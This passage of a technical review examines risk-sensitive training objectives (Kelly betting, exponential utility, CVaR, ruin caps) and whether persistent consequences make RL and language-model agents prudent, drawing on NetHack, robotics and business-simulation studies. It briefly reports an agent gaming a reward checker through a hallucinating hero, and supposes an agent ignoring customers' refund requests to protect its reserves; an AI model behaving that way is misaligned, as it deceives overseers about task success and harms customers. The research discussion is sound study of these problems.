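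Within the time limit, the careful agent can reach at most five new levels and averages 4.3, while the diver can reach up to 25 and averages 5.6. Diving is therefore the better strategy, even though the diver dies before the time limit in 98% of games and the careful agent in only 23%. With 50 levels to explore and no time limit, the careful agent would average 17.5 levels and the diver 5.7. As in the earlier example of an agent deciding whether to check its work, caution is worthwhile only if enough of the run remains.

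Winning NetHack takes far more than 5,000 steps, so an agent trained with a 5,000-step limit has little reason to save a towel to use as a blindfold against Medusa. Discounting has a similar effect. Küttler and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999 for the game's rewards in one version of their agent, so a reward 1,000 steps away counted for 37% of its value, and one 10,000 steps away for less than 0.005%.

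BALROG's progress measure has a related weakness. It records the highest levels the hero reached, so dying immediately afterwards does not lower the result. Counting only the best of several games encourages even more risk. In the example with the time limit, a diver's best of five games would average 13 new levels, while the careful agent could never exceed five. Fox and colleagues also report the best game so far, which is reasonable for finding out what an agent can achieve but measures caution poorly.

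During training, a new game starts with a healthy hero after every death. Küttler and colleagues report that 863,918,816 heroes died in their project. Each death counts in training only as lost points, unless the designers choose an objective that gives death extra weight.

An agent may put its hero in a dangerous condition to collect a reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an agent that reached the Oracle task's goal in 40% of games, far more often than its developers had expected. The reward software checked only whether the Oracle's symbol was next to the hero. The hero was hallucinating, which makes monsters look like other creatures, so the software counted a monster that looked like the Oracle as the real one.

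### Returning to saved states

Permanent death also slows exploration, because an agent that dies in a distant room has to survive the whole journey again before it can try something else there. *Go-Explore* (2019) avoids this by returning to places it has already reached. In the first stage, it groups similar game states into cells and stores a sequence of actions that leads to each cell. It then returns to a promising cell, tries random actions for 100 frames and adds any new cells it finds. *First return, then explore* (2020) is a later paper on the method.

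Suppose the way to a distant room has 20 dangerous moments, and the agent survives each one 90% of the time. It will reach the room in 12% of its attempts. To try 100 actions there, it would need to start about 820 games. If it can return to the room reliably, it needs 100 attempts after its first arrival. When Küttler and colleagues wrote their paper, Go-Explore was the leading method for Montezuma's Revenge, an old video game in which rewards are rare.

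Go-Explore's search records very little about danger. It ignores any action that ends the episode, because the action doesn't lead to a new cell. Suppose a corridor kills the hero in 98 out of 100 random attempts. The two successful attempts add the room at the other end to the list of known places, but the list doesn't include the 98 deaths. The agent also has no reason to keep a spare healing potion during the search, since it can always go back to a state where it still has one.

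The search finds routes, and a second stage, called robustification, produces a policy that can react to new situations. Whether the final agent learns caution depends on how this stage treats death. A route that worked only by luck will do badly if the hero has to complete it under varying conditions and loses reward by dying. But an agent that merely copies the successful sequence in an identical game may learn nothing about the dangers along the way.

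Go-Explore is a poor fit for NetHack. It relied on Montezuma's Revenge responding the same way every time, whereas NetHack has random events and generates a new dungeon for each game. Küttler and colleagues add that it is unclear how to decide whether two NetHack states are similar enough to belong to the same cell. Their rules do allow agents to reload saved games during training, but not during testing.

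Under these rules, researchers could train one agent with saved games and another without them, using the same number of steps, and then give both a single life in new dungeons. If the first agent got deeper but died more often from dangers it had met in training, that would suggest it had learned from saved games to explore but not to be careful. Fox and colleagues' log is a compromise, since the hero loses everything at death but the agent keeps a record of what went wrong.

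### Measuring caution separately from skill

**Survival at equal progress.** An agent may survive for a long time because it is careful, fights well or never leaves the first level. It is fairer to compare agents that have reached the same depth with similar characters. In Küttler and colleagues' results, valkyries rewarded for exploring and those rewarded for score reached about the same level, 5.1 and 4.8. The explorers had gained less fighting experience, and Küttler and colleagues suggest that avoiding fights reduces the risk of an early death. But the explorers' games were slightly shorter, at 852 steps against 908 for valkyries and 838 against 932 for monks. In a second version of the agents, which were also rewarded for reaching unfamiliar states, the explorers' games were longer for both characters, so it is unclear from these results whether avoiding fights helps. These averages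 cover entire games. A more informative measure would be the hero's chance of surviving the next 500 turns on a given level after first reaching it.

How often an agent prays or runs away is a poor measure of its judgement. RAPH's network prayed in 0.1% of its actions, but a hero can safely pray only once in a while, and a careful player needs to pray less often. Researchers could instead save the game when the hero is badly hurt and an enemy is close. They could then play many continuations from each save, with the hero fighting, fleeing or healing, to estimate which choice gives the best chance of survival, and count how often the agent makes that choice. The same program should play all the continuations, to separate caution from skill. Cupiał and colleagues' software already provides suitable moments, because it returns control to the model whenever the hero loses health.

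Choosing to retreat is more revealing when it requires giving something up. In one of Cupiał and colleagues' games, GPT-5 was trapped in a vault with a guard who demanded that it drop its gold. None of the 78 programs could drop gold, so after several failed attempts the model used basic actions to drop it and leave. It gave up a resource to keep playing, though one game is not enough to tell whether it would do so consistently.

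**Unused reserves at death.** The environment lists the hero's possessions at every step, so researchers can check what was left when the hero died. A hero who loses health over ten turns and dies with three known healing potions probably had a chance to use them. Researchers should exclude potions the agent had not identified and sudden deaths such as drowning. They would also need to check whether the agent considered the potions, because it may have forgotten them, as some of the shopkeeping agents forgot their own notes. A hero can also die with an empty pack after wasting its items, like the tourist who eats everything at the start. Researchers could distinguish waste from necessity by checking when the hero used each item.

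## Objectives for losses that cannot be recovered, worked on a repeated bet

A trained agent that dies in NetHack loses only the points it could still have earned. A developer who wants permanent losses to count for more can change the agent's objective without changing the environment. An objective is risk-sensitive if it depends on the spread or the worst outcomes of the return as well as its average. Several such objectives lead to very different behaviour in the same situation.

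A repeated bet is simple enough that we can compare the objectives exactly. An agent starts with $100 and makes ten bets. Before each bet, it decides how much of its money to stake. It has a 60% chance of winning an amount equal to the stake and a 40% chance of losing the stake. It cannot borrow, so it is ruined if its money reaches zero. The terminal reward is the money it has after the tenth bet.

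### Why the average favours staking everything

Each dollar staked earns 20 cents on average, because 0.6 × $1 − 0.4 × $1 = $0.20. An agent that stakes everything therefore multiplies its expected wealth by 1.2 with every bet, and its mean final wealth is

$100 × 1.2¹⁰ ≈ $619.

All of this average comes from the outcome where the agent wins ten times in a row and has $102,400, which happens with probability 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The other 99.4% of the time it has nothing.

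Backward induction confirms that no other strategy has a higher mean. With one bet left, a staked dollar is worth $1.20 on average. With two left, a dollar held back is still worth $1.20, while a staked dollar has a 60% chance of becoming two dollars worth $1.20 each, or $1.44 on average. The same comparison applies to every earlier bet. In the example of the agent checking its work, the risk of ruin was enough to make caution the best policy, because each later task was worth a fixed amount. Here later winnings grow with the agent's wealth, so the rare runs that make a fortune raise the mean by more than the ruined runs lower it.

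Now suppose the agent stakes 20% of its money each time. Its mean falls to $100 × 1.04¹⁰, or about $148. The most likely result is six wins and four losses, which leave

$100 × 1.2⁶ × 0.8⁴ ≈ $122,

in whatever order they come. If it stakes 40%, the mean rises to $216, but six wins and four losses leave only $98. The agent has then won as often as it should expect to, on bets that were all in its favour, and still lost money. A 40% gain followed by a 40% loss multiplies wealth by 1.4 × 0.6 = 0.84, so the losses do more damage than equally large gains can repair.

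### Kelly's answer

*A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) works out how much to stake on a repeated bet. Kelly's gambler receives baseball results over a private wire while bets are still open, but the wire sometimes transmits the wrong result. Kelly noted that staking everything on each message gives the highest expected wealth, but called this "little comfort" to a gambler who would almost certainly end up broke.

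He looked instead at how fast money grows. If the agent stakes a fraction f each time and wins W of N bets, it finishes with

final wealth = starting wealth × (1 + f)ᵂ × (1 − f)ᴺ⁻ᵂ.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Over many bets the share of wins settles at 0.6, so the growth of log wealth per bet approaches

g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f).

At the maximum, the derivative of g is zero:

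0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), so 0.6 − 0.6f = 0.4 + 0.4f, and f = 0.2.

The agent should stake 20% of its money. For any even-money bet, the best fraction is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. At 20%, wealth typically grows by about 2% per bet. Growth falls to zero at a stake of about 39% and is negative above that.

The same stake maximises the expected log of final wealth after exactly ten bets. The log of final wealth is the log of $100 plus one term for each bet, so the agent can choose each stake separately, regardless of its current wealth or the number of bets left. This removes the end-of-horizon effect. Because the log of zero is minus infinity, an agent with this objective never stakes everything if it has any chance of losing, however good the odds are.

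Kelly stressed that his result depends on reinvestment. If the gambler's wife let him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings, he should choose the bet with the highest average return. A loss in one week would then leave the next week's stake unchanged.

### Exponential utility

Howard and Matheson proposed another objective in 1972. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, describe it as one of the earliest measures of risk for sequential decisions. For an agent that wants a large final wealth X, it amounts to maximising

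−(1/a) ln E[exp(−aX)],

where E stands for the average over all outcomes and a sets how strongly the agent dislikes risk. The result is in dollars and equals the certain sum that the agent would accept in place of the gamble.

With a = 0.01, ten bets of 20% are worth about $117 to the agent, more than the $100 it would keep by not betting. Staking everything is worth only 61 cents to it, despite a mean outcome of $619, because $102,400 counts for hardly more than a few hundred dollars under this formula.

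Under exponential utility, the best stake for a single bet is ln(1.5)/(2a), or about $20 when a = 0.01. This happens to match Kelly's first stake, but it doesn't change with the agent's wealth. If wealth grows to $1,000, the Kelly stake rises to $200, while the exponential-utility stake stays at about $20.

Chow and colleagues remark that a is often hard to choose. In the repeated bet, one reason is that a suitable value of a depends on the scale of the money. An agent with a = 0.01 that ran a company with $1 million in cash would still stake only about $20 on an even-money bet with these odds, so the developer would have to set a new value for every environment.

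### The average of the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, ignores good outcomes and averages the bad ones. The developer picks a share α, such as 5%, and the agent maximises its average return in the worst 5% of cases. If R is the return and q is the value that separates the worst share α from the rest,

CVaR = E[R | R ≤ q].

This simple form needs a small correction when many outcomes have exactly the value q. A formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev introduced in 2000 handles that case as well and is easier to optimise. Written for returns, it is

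CVaR = the maximum over ν of { ν − (1/α) E[max(ν − R, 0)] }.

The number ν is a trial value for the boundary. The second term subtracts the average shortfall below it, magnified by 1/α.

For an agent that stakes 20%, the worst 5% of outcomes are the runs with two wins or fewer and most of the runs with three. These runs leave between $11 and $36, and their average, the CVaR, is about $33. The CVaR is zero for an agent that stakes everything and $100 for one that never bets, so by this measure the best decision is to refuse all ten bets.

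No pattern of stakes can raise the average of the worst 5% of outcomes above the $100 the agent keeps by refusing to bet. If the chance of winning were 50% instead of 60%, the bets would be fair, and average final wealth would be $100 under every strategy. That change makes a run of ten losses about nine times as likely and multiplies the probability of every other sequence by less. The average of the worst 5% is at least as harsh, since it gives the bad outcomes up to twenty times their normal weight, so it cannot exceed $100. If the agent has to stake a constant fraction, refusing remains best until α reaches about 60%. At α = 100%, CVaR is the ordinary mean, and the agent should stake everything.

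CVaR is more useful as a limit than as a goal. Suppose the agent has to maximise its mean outcome while keeping the average of its worst 5% of outcomes at $50 or more. If it stakes the same fraction each time, it can stake about 13%, which gives a mean of $130.

### A cap on the probability of ruin

A developer may care less about the size of bad outcomes than about how often the worst one occurs. A constrained Markov decision process, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, gives the agent one quantity to maximise and a limit on another. If the environment records a cost of 1 whenever a run ends in ruin and 0 otherwise, the average cost is the probability of ruin. The problem is then

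maximise E[R], subject to P(ruin) ≤ δ.

The developer has to define ruin carefully. If it means having exactly zero dollars, an agent can stake 99% of its money every time and never be ruined. It finishes with $609 on average, but six wins and four losses leave it with less than a hundredth of a cent. A sensible definition for this bet might be finishing with less than $50.

| Stake each time | Mean | Six wins, four losses | Average of the worst 5% | Chance of finishing below $50 |
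|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 | $100 | $100 | 0% |
| 10% | $122 | $116 | $60 | 0.2% |
| 20% | $148 | $122 | $33 | 5.5% |
| 40% | $216 | $98 | $7 | 36.7% |
| 100% | $619 | $0 | $0 | 99.4% |

With a cap of 5%, the 20% stake narrowly fails. The largest constant stake allowed is about 14.5%, with a mean of $133. Raising the cap to 6% allows a stake of almost 22%. The jump is large because there are only eleven possible numbers of wins, and raising the cap increases how many of them can lead to ruin from three to four.

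A cap on the probability of ruin also treats all losses beyond the threshold as equal. If the agent has $20 and one bet left, even a win leaves it below $50, so the run counts as ruined whatever it does. Staking the whole $20 raises the mean without making ruin any more likely. Chow and colleagues note that, in general, this kind of cap does not measure the size of losses beyond the threshold, whereas CVaR does.

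### Is log wealth the right goal or a matter of taste?

Kelly claimed that his rule "has nothing to do with" how much the gambler values money. He used logarithms because they add over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to them. With probability one, a gambler who always stakes 20% will eventually overtake a gambler who always stakes any other fraction, and stay ahead forever.

But a gambler who stakes 20% can take a long time to get ahead of one who stakes 10%. After ten bets, the gambler staking 20% is ahead only 63% of the time. Kelly conceded that if the game stops after a fixed number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler compares being broke with having a fortune.

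The economist Paul Samuelson built his objection on this point. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big Though Years*, first published in 1979, Samuelson (2011) grants that a person who maximises average log wealth will almost certainly end up richer than him over a long enough series of bets. He still rejects the rule because he wants to satisfy his own taste for risk. In *The backward art of investing money*, he concludes that only people whose satisfaction grows with the logarithm of their wealth should follow it.

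The best stake can depend heavily on how the agent values wealth. Suppose satisfaction grows with the square root of wealth, as the Swiss mathematician Gabriel Cramer suggested in 1728. The agent should then stake 38% of its money on every bet. If satisfaction is instead −1/wealth, which makes poverty much worse, it should stake only 10%. Each stake is the same for ten bets as for ten thousand, so a longer run brings neither agent closer to Kelly's 20%.

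In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, Ziemba (2016) defends Kelly's rule as a practical tool but accepts most of this. He describes a simulation of 700 bets with an average profit of 14 cents per dollar staked, repeated 1,000 times, starting with $1,000 each time. The median gambler who followed the rule finished with $17,269, but the unluckiest finished with $18. Gamblers who staked half as much finished with a median of $8,043 and a minimum of $145. Only 1% of them lost more than half their money, compared with 8.4% of those who staked the full amount.

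Half stakes also protect against overconfidence. In the ten-bet example, staking 10% instead of 20% keeps about three quarters of the growth. If the agent believes its chance of winning is 60% but the true chance is 55%, a 20% stake yields no growth, while a 10% stake yields about 0.5% per bet. An agent that tends to overestimate its prospects therefore has a reason to stake less than the Kelly formula gives, regardless of its attitude to risk.

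The physicist Ole Peters tried to justify maximising the logarithm of wealth without assuming anything about a person's preferences. His argument depends on whether a process is ergodic, meaning that the average over many parallel copies equals the average over time for a single copy. The repeated bet is not ergodic. If thousands of agents each stake 40%, their average wealth grows by 8% per bet, but over a long run each agent's wealth shrinks by about 0.2% per bet. Peters (2011), in *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, argues that a person lives through only one of these histories and cannot collect money from the others, so the relevant average is the growth rate over time. Maximising that rate means maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. In a 2019 article in *Nature Physics*, Peters extended this to a general criticism of economics for assuming ergodicity without noticing.

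Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected utility, the standard economic theory of choice under risk, does not assume this. The theory ranks probability distributions by their average satisfaction. It applies to a single decision by a single person and does not require anyone to receive the average.

They also give an example in which maximising the growth rate leads to a bad choice. A person with $10,000 goes through three rounds. Under process A, each round divides the money by 1,000 for certain, which leaves less than a cent. Under process B, each round multiplies the money by ten, but has a one in 10,000 chance of dividing it by 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ instead. Process B has a more than 99.9% chance of leaving $10 million. But measured in powers of ten, average growth per round is −3 for A and about −19 for B, so maximising the growth rate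 means choosing A.

This example rules out using the growth rate for every decision. It is a weaker argument against using it for very long runs, because B's disaster becomes likely after tens of thousands of rounds. A simulated business year falls in between because it has many decisions but a definite end.

Experiments on people have not settled the question. In *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021) found that subjects behaved almost as if they maximised log wealth when gambles multiplied their money, and plain wealth when gambles added to it. This is what Peters predicts. Doctor and colleagues, who examined an earlier version of the paper, point out that the payout depended on ten rounds drawn at random from 312, and that multiplied gambles are harder to assess. People tend to be more careful when they are unsure of the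 odds, so the difference could come from confusion about the task.

Peters' argument applies differently to AI agents because parallel copies of them can actually exist. He accepts that the average over copies matters when many participants bet independently and share the proceeds. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, gives each of them $100 and pools the results. If every agent stakes everything on each of ten bets, there is a 99.8% chance that at least one wins all ten. That agent would hold $102,400, more than the $100,000 the company started with. Staking everything is therefore quite safe for the owner, even though it ruins nearly every agent.

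This works only if the bets are independent. Copies of the same model may all trust the same dishonest supplier and fail together. The suppliers and employees of a ruined shop also receive no share of the pool. The developer's choice of objective therefore depends partly on a non-mathematical judgment about whose losses to limit.

### How an algorithm learns under a limit on risk

A developer can calculate the right stake for a bet with known odds, but an agent in a simulated shop has to learn from experience, so the training algorithm must estimate the risk from recorded episodes.

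Chow and colleagues do this for a limit on CVaR. Their method works with costs, so high numbers are bad, and it combines the average cost and the limit into one expression:

average cost + λ × (CVaR of the losses − limit).

The number λ acts as a price on risk. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. The agent plays a batch of episodes with its current policy.
2. The algorithm updates ν, its estimate of the boundary between ordinary and very bad outcomes.
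3. It changes the policy to lower the average cost, giving extra weight, in proportion to λ, to episodes with losses beyond ν.
4. It raises λ if the estimated CVaR still exceeds the limit and lowers λ if there is room to spare.

The boundary adjusts fastest and the penalty weight slowest, so the faster quantities nearly settle before the slower ones move. Chow and colleagues prove that the process converges to a policy that no small change can improve, though a very different policy might still be better.

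They also show that the best policy depends on the losses the agent has already suffered in the episode. An agent near its limit should behave differently from one far from it, even if everything else is the same. Their algorithms that learn step by step therefore add a running total of these losses to the state. In the repeated bet, the agent's wealth already serves as that total. In a business simulation, the agent may have to keep the total in its notes, like the count of overdrawn days in E-Commerce Bench.

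Chow and colleagues tested their method on deciding when to accept a price and on choosing online advertisements. They report that in the advertising problem, it kept worst-case revenue above a yearly target.

### When learning from the worst runs fails

An algorithm that directly maximises CVaR learns only from its worst episodes. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) identifies two problems with this. The share α is often between 1% and 5%, so the algorithm discards 95% to 99% of its episodes. It also tends to discard the episodes in which the agent did something right, which the paper calls blindness to success.

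They demonstrate this in a small maze. Reaching the target earns 16 points, and each step loses one point, up to a total of 32. The shortest path crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard deducts an average of 32 points. The short path has the best average return, and a longer path around the zone has the best CVaR. A standard CVaR algorithm with α = 5% never learned the long path. The agent sometimes took it in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but these episodes went well and so were never among the worst 5%. In most batches, the agent wandered through all of the worst episodes without reaching the guard or the target. These episodes all had the same return of −32, so the algorithm could not use them to distinguish better actions from worse ones.

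The same thing can happen in the repeated bet. Suppose an agent in training nearly always stakes everything, and the algorithm collects 400 runs and studies the worst 20. All 20 end at zero. A run in which the agent kept some money back would end above zero, so the algorithm would discard it. Collecting more runs does not help much. Greenberg and colleagues calculate an example with batches of 400 in which the worst quarter of outcomes are identical and α is 5%, and find that the probability of the algorithm escaping within a million training steps is less than one in ten million.

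Their solution starts training with the ordinary average and gradually narrows to the worst outcomes, so that early training includes successful runs. A second program makes difficult conditions more common, for example by placing the guard in the maze more often, and the algorithm corrects for this when it calculates the CVaR. Neither change was enough alone. With only the gradual narrowing, the agent learned the short path, and with only the harder conditions, it still ignored successful runs.

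The combined method also worked in two more realistic tasks. In a driving game, the agent had to follow an erratic car closely without hitting it. The combined method avoided the rare accidents that an agent trained on the average had, and it reduced the average loss in the worst 1% of episodes by 28%. In the other task, the agent rented servers to handle user requests. An agent trained on the average kept four servers running and coped badly with sudden peaks, while the standard CVaR agent always kept eight running. The agent trained with the combined method learned to recognise peaks, so it could normally run five servers and add more when a peak arrived, which made preparing for peaks much cheaper.

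The method needs some control over the environment. A designer can raise the share of dishonest suppliers in a simulated market, but nobody can do this safely in a real shop.

### Applying these objectives to language-model agents

The agents in Greenberg and colleagues' experiments were networks with at most 32 neurons in their middle layer. A language model that runs a business for a simulated year is far larger and has far longer episodes, so the method's success with these small networks does not show that it would work for such a model. When Cupiał and colleagues trained language models on NetHack, they gave early deaths no extra weight.

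Some tests of finished models use risk-sensitive measures. The Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard from Andon Labs can display the geometric mean, which is Kelly's objective in another form because its logarithm is the average log of the final balances. This measure has a serious weakness if bankrupt runs count as zero, because a single one makes the whole mean zero. GPT-5.6 Sol's geometric mean in CEO-Bench would then be zero despite one very profitable run, the same as that of a model that failed all three times.

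A developer who trained on log wealth would have to set a floor on wealth to avoid this. If every bankrupt run counts as $1, losing $100 lowers the agent's log wealth by 4.6 units, and if it counts as one cent, the same loss lowers it by 9.2 units. The floor therefore determines how hard the agent will try to avoid ruin, and Kelly's argument gives no basis for choosing it.

CVaR is hard to estimate from a small number of runs. Testers usually report three to ten runs per model in business simulations, so the worst 5% is less than one run and they can only look at the single worst result. Training has a similar problem, because if an algorithm compares 16 attempts at a task, the worst 5% is again less than one episode. Getting 20 episodes in the tail, as in the maze, would take 400 simulated business years for each update of the model.

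The wording of the task is easier to change than the training algorithm. In a single run of the repeated bet, an instruction to "finish with as much money as possible" could justify staking everything or staking 20%. A tester could instead ask for the highest average balance with at most a 5% chance of bankruptcy, then check over many runs whether the agent meets the limit. This would show whether a model can follow a stated preference about risk, which is a different skill from having a sensible preference of its own.

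### Too much caution, and losses that others bear

In the basic example, an agent that refuses every bet satisfies any limit on losses. An agent that optimizes CVaR at 5% does refuse every bet. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* proposes dividing the average growth of log wealth by its volatility, and an agent that maximizes this ratio also stakes nothing on the same bet with a 60% chance of winning. Shrinking the stake reduces volatility faster than it reduces growth, so the ratio keeps improving. The agent gives up a typical gain of $22 to avoid a risk that many people would accept.

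Refusing the bet is safe here only because waiting costs nothing. If the agent also had to pay a fee of $10 per round, an agent that never bets would be certain to have nothing after ten rounds. Businesses with a payroll, such as the startup in YC-Bench, are in this position. An objective that takes the fee into account will make the agent accept some bets. An objective that only penalises losses from the agent's own actions will not, because those actions don't cause the fee. The penalty should therefore apply to the state the business ends up in, whether action or delay caused it.

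A more basic limit is that all of these formulas depend only on what the developer counts as the agent's return. Suppose every lost bet also costs a customer as much as it costs the agent. For each dollar staked, the agent still gains 20 cents on average, but the customer loses 40 cents, so together they lose 20 cents. Kelly's rule still gives a stake of 20%. The stakes set by exponential utility or by a cap on the agent's own ruin don't change either, because the customer's losses don't affect the agent's wealth.

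If the agent had to compensate the customer, each lost bet would cost it $2 per dollar staked. The average result per dollar staked would be 0.6 × $1 − 0.4 × $2 = −$0.20, so an agent that maximises log wealth would stop betting. In this case, making the agent pay for the damage protects the customer more than any increase in its risk aversion. An extremely cautious agent that never pays compensation might still ignore refund requests to protect its own reserves.

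A developer can also limit other people's losses directly. In Chow and colleagues' formulation, the agent minimises one cost and the constraint limits another. The second cost could be the customers' losses, with a cap on their average or on their worst 5%, if the environment records them.

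## Whether lasting consequences teach prudence

Unlike the agent in the repeated bet, which knew its odds, an agent in a shop or a dungeon has to learn from experience which actions lead to lasting losses. Its developer will want the resulting caution to carry over to unfamiliar situations. Training with persistent consequences might achieve this, but few experiments have tested it directly.

### The missing experiment

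A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same tasks for the same number of steps. The environment would reset after every task for one copy, but only after a long series of tasks for the other, so that a lost customer or a deleted file would affect the rest of the series. Both copies would then take the same test in an unfamiliar environment, where some mistakes do lasting damage and others are easy to repair. If persistent losses teach prudence, the copy trained with them should check its work more often than the other copy where damage would last, but not everywhere, since checking everything more often would only make it slower.

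The result would be easier to interpret if a developer also trained a third copy, resetting the environment after each task and deducting points for failures. In the earlier example of an agent that can check its work, failing the first of ten tasks loses the agent about 81.5 points of expected future reward. The developer could deduct 81.5 points from the third copy for that failure, and fewer for later ones, which would give it the same incentive to check. If it became as careful as the copy whose losses persist, persistence would matter only as a way of setting the size of the penalty. If it didn't, dealing with the aftermath of a mistake must teach something that a deduction does not, such as how to notice damage early.

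There appears to be no published experiment of this kind on language models, though some studies contain parts of it. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) ran agents on the same tasks with persistent state and with resets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained a lot from persistence and nearly caught up with Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which did best with resets. But the study tested finished models and scored the quality of their solutions, not how careful they had been.

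*Connect the Dots* (2026) uses reinforcement learning on chains of tasks to train a language model to gather information about its environment and use it in later tasks. According to the paper, training on chains may become equivalent to training on single tasks if an agent can earn the maximum reward on each task from scratch. Likewise, if an agent can earn the maximum reward on later tasks regardless of what it lost or broke earlier, it has no reason to avoid losses or damage.

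*Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) describes training on mobile phones, where a complete reset takes several minutes. The software only returns to the home screen after each episode, so changed files may remain in the next one, and nobody can undo a social media post from the device. The developers welcome this as preparation for real use, but they reset the phones periodically because leftover changes could make some tasks trivial. If the algorithm scores each episode separately, this persistence gives the agent little incentive to be prudent, because the damage lowers only the next episode's score.

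### Earlier work on robots and control tasks

Researchers encountered these problems years earlier in simpler agents. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016), by Zachary Lipton and colleagues, describes one in which an agent learns to avoid a catastrophe, forgets it and then repeats it. Once the agent behaves safely, its recent experience contains few catastrophes, so further training can erase what it learned from earlier ones.

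Their remedy trains a second network, the fear model, alongside the agent:

1. When a catastrophe happens, the algorithm stores the states that led up to it in a danger buffer. A setting called the fear radius determines how many steps back it goes.
2. It stores states from further back in a separate safe buffer.
3. The fear model learns to tell the two kinds of state apart.
4. When the agent updates its estimate of how good an action is, the algorithm subtracts a penalty for fear.

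The agent therefore learns towards

reward + value of the best next action − λF,

where F is the fear model's output and λ sets how much fear counts. The algorithm raises λ gradually at the start of training. The danger buffer keeps old catastrophes available after the agent has stopped causing new ones.

The fear radius works well if danger builds up over a few steps, as it does when a car drifts towards a wall. In a business, the ruinous decision may come long before the failure. Suppose a shop goes bankrupt on day 60 because of an order it placed on day 20. With a fear radius of seven days, the algorithm stores day 20 as safe, and the fear model learns that such an order is harmless.

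Other researchers tried to teach robots to put things back. *Leave No Trace* is an early method that alternates between doing the task and returning to the start. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes such forward-backward methods as training a second policy for the return. This saves human labour, but it works only if a way back exists. In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) point out that VaPRL, a method that Archit Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2021, assumes a reversible environment.

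Nathan Grinsztajn and colleagues proposed in 2021 that an agent could learn from the order of events which actions are reversible. Their classifier judges whether a change from one state to another is more likely than the reverse. An agent that often sees a vase break and never sees the pieces reassemble can conclude that breaking is irreversible. But Shaik and Venkataraman note that two identical moments look the same in either order. An object that has fallen out of reach stays still, so the classifier can't distinguish an object at rest from one that the robot has lost for good.

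*Learning to Undo* (2025) adds that the classifier considers only a fixed window of time and applies one threshold everywhere, so it can miss changes that are reversible but slow to reverse. Its own method estimates reversibility from the agent's experience and rolls back when an action turns out badly. *When to Ask for Help* instead trains a classifier to recognise irreversible states, so that the agent can ask a human for help.

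Shaik and Venkataraman tested several of these methods in simulated robot tasks with traps of adjustable size. One task has a sink that pulls the agent in with more force than its motors can overcome. A matched version has a sink that looks the same but pulls weakly enough for the agent to escape. With the largest trap, agents using *Leave No Trace* and a similar method called R3L almost always got stuck in the first version and never in the second. In a more realistic task, a robot arm had to move objects near the edge of a table. As the targets got closer to the edge, the share of runs ending in an irrecoverable state rose from 10% to 95% for agents without resets and stayed at zero for agents with resets.

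Over a long run, even a small risk at each step will probably leave an agent stuck in a trap, where it learns nothing more about the task. If the chance of falling into a trap is 0.1% at every step, the agent has a 37% chance of avoiding one for 1,000 steps and less than a 0.005% chance for 10,000.

These results show that permanent losses can stop an agent from learning before it has learned to avoid them. The copy trained with persistent losses in the proposed experiment would therefore still need a fresh start after going bankrupt, or it could spend most of its training in that state. The results do not show that resets make agents careful. In one task with a four-legged robot, the reset simply came before the joints had time to fail.

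One agent in these tests, MoReFree, plans with a learned model of its environment. It fell into the sink while exploring, but its final policy crossed the sink at high speed without getting stuck. This skill may be of little use near a different kind of trap.

### Lost customers at a produce wholesaler

The closest experiment with a language model comes from the company Oro AI. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) built SMB Bench, a simulation in which an agent buys fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler for 90 days. If restaurants and caterers receive less than they ordered, they order less in later weeks. After three weeks of 10% shortfalls, the wholesaler loses two thirds of their business. The agent can protect these customers with a standing order to buy missing goods locally, at about two and a half times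 the wholesale price.

Each business also has a version in which customers never react to shortfalls, and the two versions look identical on the first day. Researchers can therefore check whether an agent changes its behaviour because of the lasting damage or would have changed it anyway.

Bansal and colleagues first tested finished models, and most did not learn from the damage in time. They examined 323 runs of nine models in which customers reacted. In 69 runs, the agent wrote that its own shortfalls had caused the fall in orders, but it protected all six customers within three days in only 12 of those runs. Grok 4.7 made the connection in 26 runs and never acted on it that quickly. These agents could describe a problem without changing their behavior, much like Claudius, which went back to offering discounts soon after announcing an end to them.

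There were exceptions. In one run, Gemini 4 Argon protected two customers on day 2 and left four unprotected. On the morning of day 10, it detected that orders from the unprotected customers had roughly halved while the others' had not, and it protected those four. But no model reliably increased protection more in runs where customers reacted than in runs where they didn't. Some had little room to do so, since Argon already had full protection by day 14 and GPT-6 Astra had 93.5%.

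Bansal and colleagues then trained Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, on four of the businesses:

1. The software restored an earlier run, by another model, to a morning between day 60 and day 85.
2. Qwen played four continuations from that morning to the end, with the same random events in each.
3. A continuation scored 1 if it finished with more profit than the original run and 0 if it did not.
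4. The algorithm reinforced the successful continuations relative to the others. A single success among four received a weight of +3, and each failure received −1. If all four had the same score, they taught the model nothing.

The agent's losses persisted until day 89, but nobody trained a matched agent with resets between days. Training was also short, with only 64 continuations in 16 groups of four. In half of the groups, all four succeeded or all four failed, so those groups had no effect on the model.

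Bansal and colleagues used a fifth business to choose the instructions and kept a sixth for the final test. Each version of Qwen ran the sixth business 12 times.

| Result on the unseen business | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |
| Times the agent withdrew protection, per run | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Runs with full protection from the first day | 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
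| Runs that lost more than $10,000 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 |

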